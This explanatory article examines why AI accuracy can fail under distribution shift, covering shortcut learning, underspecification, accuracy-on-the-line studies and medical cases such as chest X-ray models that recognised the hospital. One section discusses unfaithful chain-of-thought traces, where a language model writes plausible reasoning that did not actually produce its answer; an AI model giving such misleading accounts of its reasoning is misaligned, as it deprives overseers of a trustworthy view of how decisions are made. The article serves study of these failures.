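# Right answers from faulty reasoning: why AI accuracy can fail when conditions change, and what that means for consequential decisions

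## What are reasoning quality, accuracy and distribution shift?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually summarize a system's performance by its accuracy, the share of test cases on which its output matches a reference answer. Accuracy describes performance only on the population of cases that the test was drawn from. Distribution shift occurs when the system is later used on a different population. Accuracy also does not measure reasoning quality, which concerns how the system arrives at its answers. Reasoning quality matters under distribution shift because a system that relies on an incidental feature of the test cases will keep answering correctly only where that feature is present.

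Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category) to tell whether a patch of tissue from a breast cancer patient contains tumour. They then tested the classifiers on patches from a hospital that was not in the training data and whose staining and imaging differed. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is what random guessing would give, to 95%. Their original scores therefore gave no way to tell which of them would do well at the new hospital.

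### Accuracy belongs to a population of cases

For a test of N cases, the formula is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

where yᵢ is the reference answer to case i, ŷᵢ is the system's output, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, score language models this way on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with reference answers. The test average is an estimate of a larger quantity: the probability that the system is right on a case drawn at random from a distribution D, meaning a population of cases with its particular frequencies. Cases from the same population as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. Adding test cases from D sharpens the estimate for D and does nothing for any other population.

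Suppose a triage tool, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, is right on 98% of straightforward patients and 68% of patients with several illnesses at once. At a hospital where nine patients in ten are straightforward, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95%. At a hospital where the two groups are equally common, it is 83%. The tool's accuracy on each group is the same at both hospitals, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of patients.

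Theory sets only a loose limit on how much a model's accuracy can change between populations. Its accuracies on two populations can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is 0.4, a model that scores 95% on one population is guaranteed only 55% on the other. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) state in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if nothing can be assumed about how new cases differ, performance on them can be arbitrarily poor.

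In practice, accuracy under the old conditions often does predict accuracy under new ones. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that the relationship was almost perfect on many shifts. For 1,060 models trained to classify small photographs, a straight line through suitably rescaled accuracies explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a freshly collected test set. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. The models usually scored lower on the new cases, so the line predicts which model will do better, but it gives the actual accuracy only after someone has tested several models on the new population. The tumour slides showed no such line. A high score is therefore real evidence in many settings, but a buyer can't tell from the score alone whether theirs is one of them.

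### Four ways a population can change

If x is the input and y is the outcome, the population is a joint distribution P(x, y). It can be written as P(x) · P(y | x), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of the outcome given the input, or as P(y) · P(x | y), the distribution of outcomes times the distribution of the input given the outcome. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the standard kinds of shift by fixing one factor in either product and letting the other change.

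In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set.

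**The outcome becomes more or less common.** In label shift, which medical researchers call prevalence shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. In the data for *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 masses were malignant at one site and 447 of 449 at another. Accuracy can stay the same after such a shift even as a tool's flags become less reliable. A tool that flags 90% of malignant masses and clears 90% of benign ones is 90% accurate whatever the mix. If half the masses are malignant, 90% of its flags are correct, but if one in ten is malignant, only half are. The shift also disrupts calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) note in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that simple models are easy to correct for this change.

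**The relation between input and outcome changes.** This is called concept shift. P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), gives an example. When psychiatrists redefined autism in the fifth edition of their diagnostic manual, the same clinical note could call for a different label. Hospitals can also use different reference answers at the same time. One may judge triage against admission to intensive care and another against expert consensus, according to *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies*.

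**The mix of subgroups changes.** The triage arithmetic above was an example. Lasko and colleagues note that a disease often has several subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a score can even rise at a new site that sees more of the easy ones. A developer could inflate a test score in the same way, by including more easy cases. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a simulation in which performance dropped considerably when the cases were restricted to patients with additional illnesses.

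When a model moves to a new setting, more than one kind of shift usually occurs. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) took models trained on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and applied them, unaltered, to 301 children in Düsseldorf. This is external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. The Düsseldorf children were younger, and more of them had appendicitis (76% against 57%). Recorded ultrasound findings showed the appendix in 24% of them, against 65% in Regensburg. Surgeons operated on 81% of the Düsseldorf children and 38% of the Regensburg children. This gap is much wider than the difference in disease, so the hospitals probably also differed in whom they chose to operate on. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that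 a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The best diagnostic model in Düsseldorf had an AUROC of 0.85, down from 0.96 in Regensburg. Retraining with four fifths of the Düsseldorf data raised this only to 0.87.

The direction of a shift also matters. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied predictions of death in hospital for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way. A symmetric measure of distance between the two groups could not have captured this difference, because it gives the same value in both directions.

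It can also be hard to tell from a system's behaviour which kind of shift has happened. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that when COVID-19 reached those hospitals, the share of patients who set off a widely used alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) rose from 9% to 21%. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the trouble at one of the health systems involved to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker mix of patients. They did not measure the alert's accuracy, and their alert counts are consistent with either explanation.

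### Shifted inputs and ambiguous inputs

Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous inputs pose different problems. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognize dogs from photographs and is then given drawings of them. The drawings are shifted inputs because the training data included no drawings, but they are not ambiguous, since any child can name the animal. An input is ambiguous when its information does not settle one right answer, even for an expert.

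*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the outcome for an input x as following a distribution, P(y | x). A single fixed answer is the special case where one outcome has all the probability. For the drawing, "dog" has nearly all of it. Suppose instead that a child has abdominal pain, middling blood values and an ultrasound that failed to show the appendix, and that 70 in 100 such children have appendicitis. This child may be entirely typical of the training data, but even the best possible rule errs on 30 of the 100. More varied training data would help with the drawing, but neither it nor better reasoning would reduce those 30 errors without another test or some hours of observation.

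In emergency triage, patients differ between hospitals, and any one patient's record can also have gaps. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a paper on triage by language models, treats these as separate problems.

### Three meanings of "reasoning quality"

When people praise or criticise an AI system's reasoning, they may mean the computation inside the system, the soundness of the reasoning it writes down, or how faithfully that written reasoning reflects the computation.

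The internal computation is the process that turns the input into the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a right answer reveals little about this process. One benchmark question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A language model (a system that generates text, such as ChatGPT) can answer "appeal to ignorance" by recalling a definition, whereas other questions require a search through several intermediate steps, yet both kinds of correct answer are scored the same.

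Soundness is a property of a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, to judging whether the text seems plausible. In logic, a sound argument must also have only true premises. A standard between these two is more useful for an AI system. The steps must be correct, and so must any claim the system adds, but facts supplied by the user or the record are taken as given. A reasoning fault is then a false claim, an invalid step or an irrelevant basis for the answer, even if the answer is right.

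Coherence is a weaker property than soundness, because a trace can be free of contradictions and still be wrong from start to finish. Şenol and colleagues used software to look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences in the traces of seven language models on four benchmarks. They found no statistically significant correlation between coherence and accuracy across the 28 model-benchmark pairs, though with so few data points they could have missed a modest one. Because they measured coherence, their finding doesn't settle whether soundness and accuracy are correlated.

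A trace is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the question through the trace to the answer. If the trace is unfaithful, the question determines the answer by a route that bypasses the trace, even if the text looks convincing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this convincing appearance "plausibility". A trace can be sound or faithful without being both. A model may write down a wrong rule and then apply it, which makes the trace faithful but unsound. It may also recall an answer and add a flawless derivation that had no influence on that answer, which makes the trace sound but unfaithful.

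How much of this an outsider can inspect depends on the type of system.

| System | Internal computation | Soundness of the trace | Faithfulness of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Hard to interpret; outsiders can alter images and compare the outputs | No written trace | No written trace |
| Simple risk score | Open: anyone with the formula can read the factors and weights | The formula serves as the trace, and a specialist can judge each weight | Automatic, since the formula is the computation |
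| Language model | Closed to outsiders for many leading systems, and hard to interpret | Open to reading, recalculation or formal proof | Open only to indirect tests, such as changing a step and watching the answer |

A perturbation test alters a case in a controlled way to check that the output changes only when it should. It works on all three systems because it doesn't require access to their internal workings.

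Lasko and colleagues retell a case that shows the advantage of a readable score. A 1997 model predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma were more likely to survive than others, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the researchers wanted to know whom they could safely treat at home, where a patient with asthma would be in greater danger. In 2015 another team, working with an interpretable model, could see the odd weight on asthma and recognise the problem. Lasko and colleagues argue that the model correctly predicted who survives with usual hospital care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who could safely be treated at home. On that view, whether the basis for a prediction is sound depends partly on what the user is asking.

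### Right and wrong answers, sound and faulty reasoning

All four combinations can occur in one hypothetical task, in which a system must calculate a child's dose of a drug at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight.

- **Right answer, sound reasoning.** The child weighs 20 kg. The system multiplies and answers 300 mg.
- **Right answer, faulty reasoning.** For the same child, the system relies on a false rule that every child gets 300 mg. The answer is correct, and will be for every child of 20 kg.
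- **Wrong answer, faulty reasoning.** The system applies its fixed rule to a child of 12 kg, who should get 180 mg.
- **Wrong answer, sound reasoning.** The record says 20 kg, but a nurse weighed the child in pounds. The system multiplies correctly and answers 300 mg. The child weighs about 9 kg and should get roughly 136 mg.

Wrong facts of the last kind reach real systems. Lasko and colleagues mention test results labelled with the wrong units within a single dataset, and Finlayson and colleagues describe routine updates to record-keeping software that unintentionally change the definitions of a model's inputs. Ambiguity can also lead sound reasoning to a wrong answer, as in the example of the 30 children in 100 above.

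On a test made up of 20 kg children, the fixed 300 mg rule scores 100%, just as multiplication does, so accuracy cannot reveal its faulty reasoning. Trained models can similarly rely on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A model needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on data of that kind. The paper distinguishes this from underspecification, in which many different models pass the same test equally well but behave differently elsewhere, so the test cannot show which one is sound.

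### What makes a decision consequential

Accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one error each, although some errors matter far more than others. Whether a decision is consequential depends on how badly a mistake would harm the person affected and how easily it could be undone. A doctor can ignore the result of an unnecessary blood test, but a surgeon cannot put back a healthy appendix. If errors do little harm and show up quickly, people can try out a system without knowing how it reaches its answers and correct it in use. They cannot rely on this approach when serious harm occurs before the error is found.

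The person affected may also be entitled to reasons. If an agency refuses someone's benefit claim and explains why, they can challenge a false statement about their income or a rule that does not apply to them. Knowing that the system is right 95% of the time does not help them, because that figure is measured across all claimants and they can learn little from it about their own claim. Şenol and colleagues make the related point that, in settings where auditors examine how a system reasons, a single accuracy score leaves out information needed to decide whether to deploy it.

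## How can a system be right for the wrong reasons, and when does that stop working?

The developers of the skin cancer classifier did not have to tell it to look for ink. They supplied photographs with diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusted the model's weights to reduce its errors on those photographs. Using any feature that correlates with the diagnosis reduces the errors, even if the feature has nothing to do with cancer. Developers then usually test a model on cases set aside at random from the same collection. If doctors inked most of the malignant lesions in the training photographs, they also inked most of those in the test photographs, so a model that relies on ink will pass the test.

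### Why training settles on a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. Testing on held-out pictures made the same way can rule out mere memorisation of the training set, but it can't rule out a Shortcut that works on all pictures made that way.

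The same thing happens with real photographs. Classifiers trained on pictures of cows on grass can fail to recognize a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger collections don't fix this, because the cows people photograph are usually on grass, and more pictures repeat that pattern.

Suppose a model can use either of two rules to make a yes-or-no diagnosis. One uses the real signal and is right 85% of the time everywhere. The other uses a shortcut and is right 95% of the time in the test data but 60% of the time in use.

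1. On 1,000 test cases, the shortcut rule gets 950 right and the signal rule 850. Anyone who chooses by test accuracy chooses the shortcut.
2. Giving the model both features doesn't help. If the two rules err independently, they disagree on 185 of the 1,000 test cases, and the shortcut is right in about 143 of those. The most accurate policy on the test data is to follow the shortcut every time.
3. In use, the shortcut rule gets 600 of 1,000 cases right and the signal rule still gets 850. They now disagree on 430 cases, and the shortcut is right in only 90 of them.

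The developer picked the shortcut because it was 10 points more accurate in testing, but it turns out to be 25 points less accurate in use. The shortcut would still be more accurate overall if more than about 71% of the cases in use resembled the test data, because 0.71 × 95 + 0.29 × 60 is roughly 85, the alternative's accuracy.

In this example the shortcut has a better test score than the real signal, but training can also settle on a shortcut that predicts worse. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, generated artificial cases in which the real signal always matched the label and a shortcut matched it about 90% of the time. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the signal's, and each case had 298 columns of random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such cases got all of them right. On new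 cases where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. A model that used only the real signal would have scored 100% on both the training cases and the new ones.

The model relies on the shortcut because doing so requires smaller weights. The standard training method, if it runs long enough, approaches the smallest weights that separate all the training cases by a fixed margin. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut moves the output as far as a weight of 1 on the signal. That small weight is enough to classify nine in ten training cases correctly. The model fits the remaining tenth largely by memorising their random noise, which is useless on new cases. Puli and colleagues also designed training objectives that push all cases towards the same margin, and these reduced the reliance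 on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. The tendency therefore comes partly from common training methods, and developers can change it.

Other theoretical work also finds that ease of learning matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls how readily a network picks up a feature its "availability", and finds that a network can favour a more available feature over one that predicts the label better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on data where the real signal is whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative on its own. The shortcut is simpler because the network can read it directly. During training, the shortcut competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

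### Equal scores, different behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. The rule a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data. D'Amour and colleagues show that it can also depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

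They introduce underspecification with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak when D is 10, compared with under 5% when D is 2.

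Their medical case is a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from the United States and from eye hospitals in India. The researchers produced ten versions that differed only in their random starting values at the final stage of training. They tested these on 3,712 standard photographs and on 287 taken with a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions' AUROC scores varied more on the new camera. Smaller test sets always produce more spread, but the researchers found that chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 7 times in 1,000. Two of the versions had similar calibration on all four familiar types of camera and clearly different calibration on the new one. The experiment shows that hidden differences exist, but with ten versions and one new camera,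 it gives little evidence of how large they usually are.

In a genetic example from the same paper, researchers built 1,000 scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, each from a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All performed about equally well on British participants. How the scores ranked on British participants was only weakly related to how they ranked on others, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (1 would mean the same order in both groups, and 0 no relation).

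For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They trained five copies from scratch and then adapted each copy 20 times to each task, varying only the random seed, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer either to someone named by profession or to another person. The wording settled the answer, but a model could instead go by whether men or women usually do the job. The correlation between a model's gender leanings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted where it fell in this range (rank correlation 0.08).

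They repeated the exercise with a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, the second tends to follow from the first. One stress test removed that pattern, and standard scores barely predicted how models did on it (rank correlation 0.07). Standard scores were a better predictor of how models handled spelling mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.4.

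These results are more hopeful than the ink-mark case, where a model had to use the marks to get the best possible test score. The pronoun models with weak gender associations scored about as well as those with strong ones, so a developer could have had the better behaviour with little or no loss in score, but could not have identified those models from the standard test.

### How much accuracy can depend on reasoning

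Suppose models A and B each get 95 of 100 test cases right. A reaches 90 of its right answers by sound reasoning, and B reaches 60 that way. The population then shifts, and each model is tested on new cases corresponding to the ones it got right. It still gets 95% right where its original reasoning was sound, but only 40% where it wasn't.

A: 90 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.40 = 85.5 + 2 = 87.5

B: 60 × 0.95 + 35 × 0.40 = 57 + 14 = 71

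The 16.5-point gap is the difference in the number of soundly reached answers times the difference in survival rates (30 × 0.55). If either difference is zero, the models' scores stay equal. The survival rates are invented, so the calculation shows how a gap can arise but doesn't measure its size in real systems.

The calculation assumes that the two survival rates are the same for both models, although B's shortcuts might survive the shift more often than A's. It also assumes that the five wrong answers stay wrong. If the shift turned all of them right, both models would gain five points and the gap would not change. A more serious assumption is that someone has sorted the answers correctly, which is hard because traces can be unfaithful. If A had reached 20 of its 90 apparently sound answers in some other way, and those 20 survived at the lower rate, A would fall to 76.5 and lose most of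 its advantage.

The result also depends on what the shift breaks.

| What the shift does | Soundly reached answers that survive | Other right answers that survive | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut mostly fails | 95% | 40% | 87.5 | 71 |
| The shortcut mostly holds | 95% | 80% | 89.5 | 85 |
| The right answers change and the shortcut follows them | 50% | 70% | 48.5 | 54.5 |

The case in the last row can occur under concept shift. Suppose doctors adopt a new definition of malignancy and mark lesions with ink accordingly. A classifier that relies on the ink will still match their diagnoses, while one that correctly applies the old definition will not.

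### Higher test accuracy usually carries over

The leading models usually keep their lead when conditions change, which we would not expect if high scores often depended on fragile shortcuts. The main evidence for this is the close relationship Miller and colleagues found between models' accuracy under old and new conditions.

In their plots each dot is one model. Its horizontal position is its accuracy on the original test set, and its vertical position is its accuracy on the new one. Both axes use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This spreads out the crowded region near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. On many shifts the dots then fall close to a straight line,

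Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion and a and b are constants for that pair of test sets. In one of their simulations, a is 0.7 and b is roughly zero. Models with 90%, 95% and 99% on the old test would then score about 82%, 88% and 95% on the new one.

The line held for very different kinds of model, from old methods that look up the most similar training cases to large neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, moved its dot along the line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set. For the satellite images, each model's score was its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst, so the pattern there isn't just a result of averaging over regions.

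There were exceptions besides the tumour slides. For wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. For small photographs with added random speckle, it explained 44% of the variation, or 93% when the speckle had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Training on randomly altered copies of the tumour slides narrowed the spread at the new hospital but did not remove it.

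Miller and colleagues also prove, in a simple case, that linear classifiers fall close to a line when the direction of the shift is random and so unrelated to what the models have learned. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. The failure of a shortcut resembles this second case because the change affects the feature the models use, even though nobody intends it.

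*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets in its audit still show the line, which suggests that they leave the harmful shortcuts intact. This is a good reason not to treat the line as proof that models have learned the real signal, but the line can still be useful to a buyer. Several of these datasets come from real cameras and satellites, and if moving between them seldom breaks a shortcut, many ordinary changes in conditions may not break one either.

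### When the better-scoring model does worse

Reversals occur in real data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, reused the tumour slides. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the ten resulting groups, models with slightly higher accuracy at the original hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern became obvious when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features.

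They also explain how earlier researchers could have missed the inverse relation. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten groups in one plot, the falling trends vanished and the dots formed a vertical line, as in an earlier large study. They also trained models with ordinary methods on five more datasets, and four showed inverse relations to some extent. On such data, a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest on familiar cases would discard the versions that do best on unfamiliar ones.

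Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one set of conditions in which networks that are more accurate on familiar cases are less accurate on shifted ones. They used satellite images with 30 kinds of label, strengthened the link between label and region of the world to create a shortcut, and corrupted each label with a probability of one half. They then trained more than 400 networks in various configurations. The negative relation appeared among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and training stopped before the networks had memorised them. In a similar experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relation was positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high ones.

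A model can't reproduce a wrong label from the real signal, because the signal points to the right label. It has to put weight on details that single out that case but have no bearing on the answer, which are called nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on familiar inputs, but a shift in conditions can change many nuisance features at once in a direction that pushes the model toward wrong answers. For a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the chance of getting a previously correct case wrong after such a shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features the model uses and with the smallest weight it gives them. The proof assumes that the shift tends to move these features in the direction that, given the model's weights, favors the wrong answer, and that the case was not too far from the decision boundary before the shift.

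More data can make this worse, because if a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear experiments with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on familiar cases and lowered it on shifted ones. But corrupting labels with a probability of one half is extreme, and few developers would knowingly train on such data. In the image experiments, the shortcut alone did not reverse the positive relation between accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy on shifted ones, and stopping training early was enough to keep that relation positive.

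### What an average can hide

Even when models that are more accurate on the original test are also more accurate on shifted cases overall, they aren't necessarily more accurate on every subset of those cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted cases each one got right. They then searched for the subset of cases on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy on the original test.

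Researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on those images. In other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) made up about half of the online comments, between a quarter and two fifths of the tumour slides, depending on the hospital, and only 6% of the sketches.

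Three quarters of the cases can follow one trend while the whole population follows the opposite one. Suppose that model P is right on 70% of the large subset, which is 77% of the population, and on 90% of the remaining cases, while model Q is right on 72% and 60%. P then scores about 75% overall and Q about 69%, even though Q is more accurate in the subset that contains most patients.

The researchers tested several ordinary explanations. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the procedure was not just collecting difficult images. The reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the researchers chose the subset with one family of models and tested it with another, so it extends to new models. The checks don't show that anyone could have recognised the affected patients beforehand, because the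 procedure needs the right answers to find them. The X-ray subset looked much like the full set, with a condition of the lining of the lungs appearing in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set.

A negative correlation means only that higher-scoring models tended to do worse on the cases where it was found, not that the best one did worst. Some accounts overstate this finding. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warns that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. The paper's own wording has become more careful: an earlier version described the positive line as "often an artifact" of pooling different cases, while Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that it "can be" one.

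The evidence on large pretrained models is mixed. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of pictures and text, without training them further on these tasks. On the subsets where the other models showed a reversal, these models' correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't count this as robustness, because the original and shifted images may both have been new to these models or both in their training data, and in either case there would be no shift between the two.

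Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, found that large pretrained audio models are still vulnerable to changes in background sound. They built 16,378 clips in which a target sound, such as coughing, plays over a quieter background, such as a vacuum cleaner. A system receives one or five labelled clips of each kind of sound and must then classify new clips. Many methods, including some that used large pretrained models to process the sound, did much worse when the backgrounds didn't match those in the labelled clips. Methods that were similarly accurate on matched backgrounds could differ markedly when the backgrounds changed. Systems that learn from so few examples are especially likely to rely on the background, since one clip of coughing can't show that the vacuum cleaner is irrelevant. The result may therefore not carry over to systems with plenty of training data.

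### When a higher score is good evidence

Teney and colleagues describe what the different shapes of these plots usually mean. Anyone with accuracy figures for several comparable models in both the old and new settings can use their scheme to get a direct answer.

| Shape of the plot | Usual explanation | What a higher score in the old setting tells a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | The model will probably do better in the new setting too |
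| Vertical line or scattered dots | Underspecification | Little, because models with similar scores behave differently |
| Flat line at low accuracy | The shift is severe | Nothing useful, because every model fails |
| Falling line | Training favours features that mislead in the new setting | The model will probably do worse |

Most buyers have no such plot. A higher score is still reasonable evidence if the lead is large and the new cases differ from the old only as much as one batch of photographs ordinarily differs from the next. It is weak evidence if the candidates' scores are nearly equal, if the model has memorised many wrong labels, or if someone can name a feature of the old setting, such as ink or a familiar background, that will be missing or mean something else in the new one. Even a rising line describes only the average case, so a hospital that mainly treats one group of patients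 needs figures for that group.

Some methods estimate accuracy in a new setting without labelled cases, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that they fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where a buyer would need them most. Labelled cases from the new setting are more reliable, and a small sample may be enough. In the first worked example, the signal rule would get about 85 of a random hundred new cases right and the shortcut about 60, so a sample of that size would almost always favour the signal rule. Further cases from the old setting would favour the shortcut, however many were added.

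## Which deployed prediction systems failed after good test results?

Many hospitals install prediction systems without first testing them on their own patients, and some of these systems have turned out to be much less accurate there than their developers reported. The model may have relied on a shortcut instead of the right signals. A model that uses the right signals can also fail if the outcome is more or less common than it was in the test data, the inputs are of poorer quality, or the system doesn't fit the way a clinic works.

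The best-documented shortcuts are in research models for chest X-rays. The systems that reached daily use had problems mainly for other reasons. One reason missing from the list above is that a developer can define the right answer badly.

| System | Where it ran | Main cause of the trouble | Did the model rely on the wrong thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and COVID-19 X-ray models | Research only | Shortcut | Yes |
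| Epic sepsis alert, first version | Hundreds of US hospitals | Badly defined right answer, harder mix of patients | Partly |
| Epic sepsis alert, second version | More than 700 US hospitals | Sepsis is uncommon, so most alerts are false | No sign of it |
| Retinal screening in Thailand | 11 clinics | Poor images, slow internet, extra appointments | No sign of it |
| Maternal-risk model in Nigeria | Test on clinic records | Not established | Unknown |

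### Chest X-ray models that recognized the hospital

In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, a neural network that they said detected pneumonia on chest X-rays at the level of a radiologist. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the model to test whether it would work at other hospitals. They trained one version on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

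Even the 0.931 was misleading. The same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It scored higher on the combined set because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's, so a model could rank most pairs of patients correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two institutions. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

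The researchers then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the institutions varied. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gives the results.

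| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the same two institutions | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
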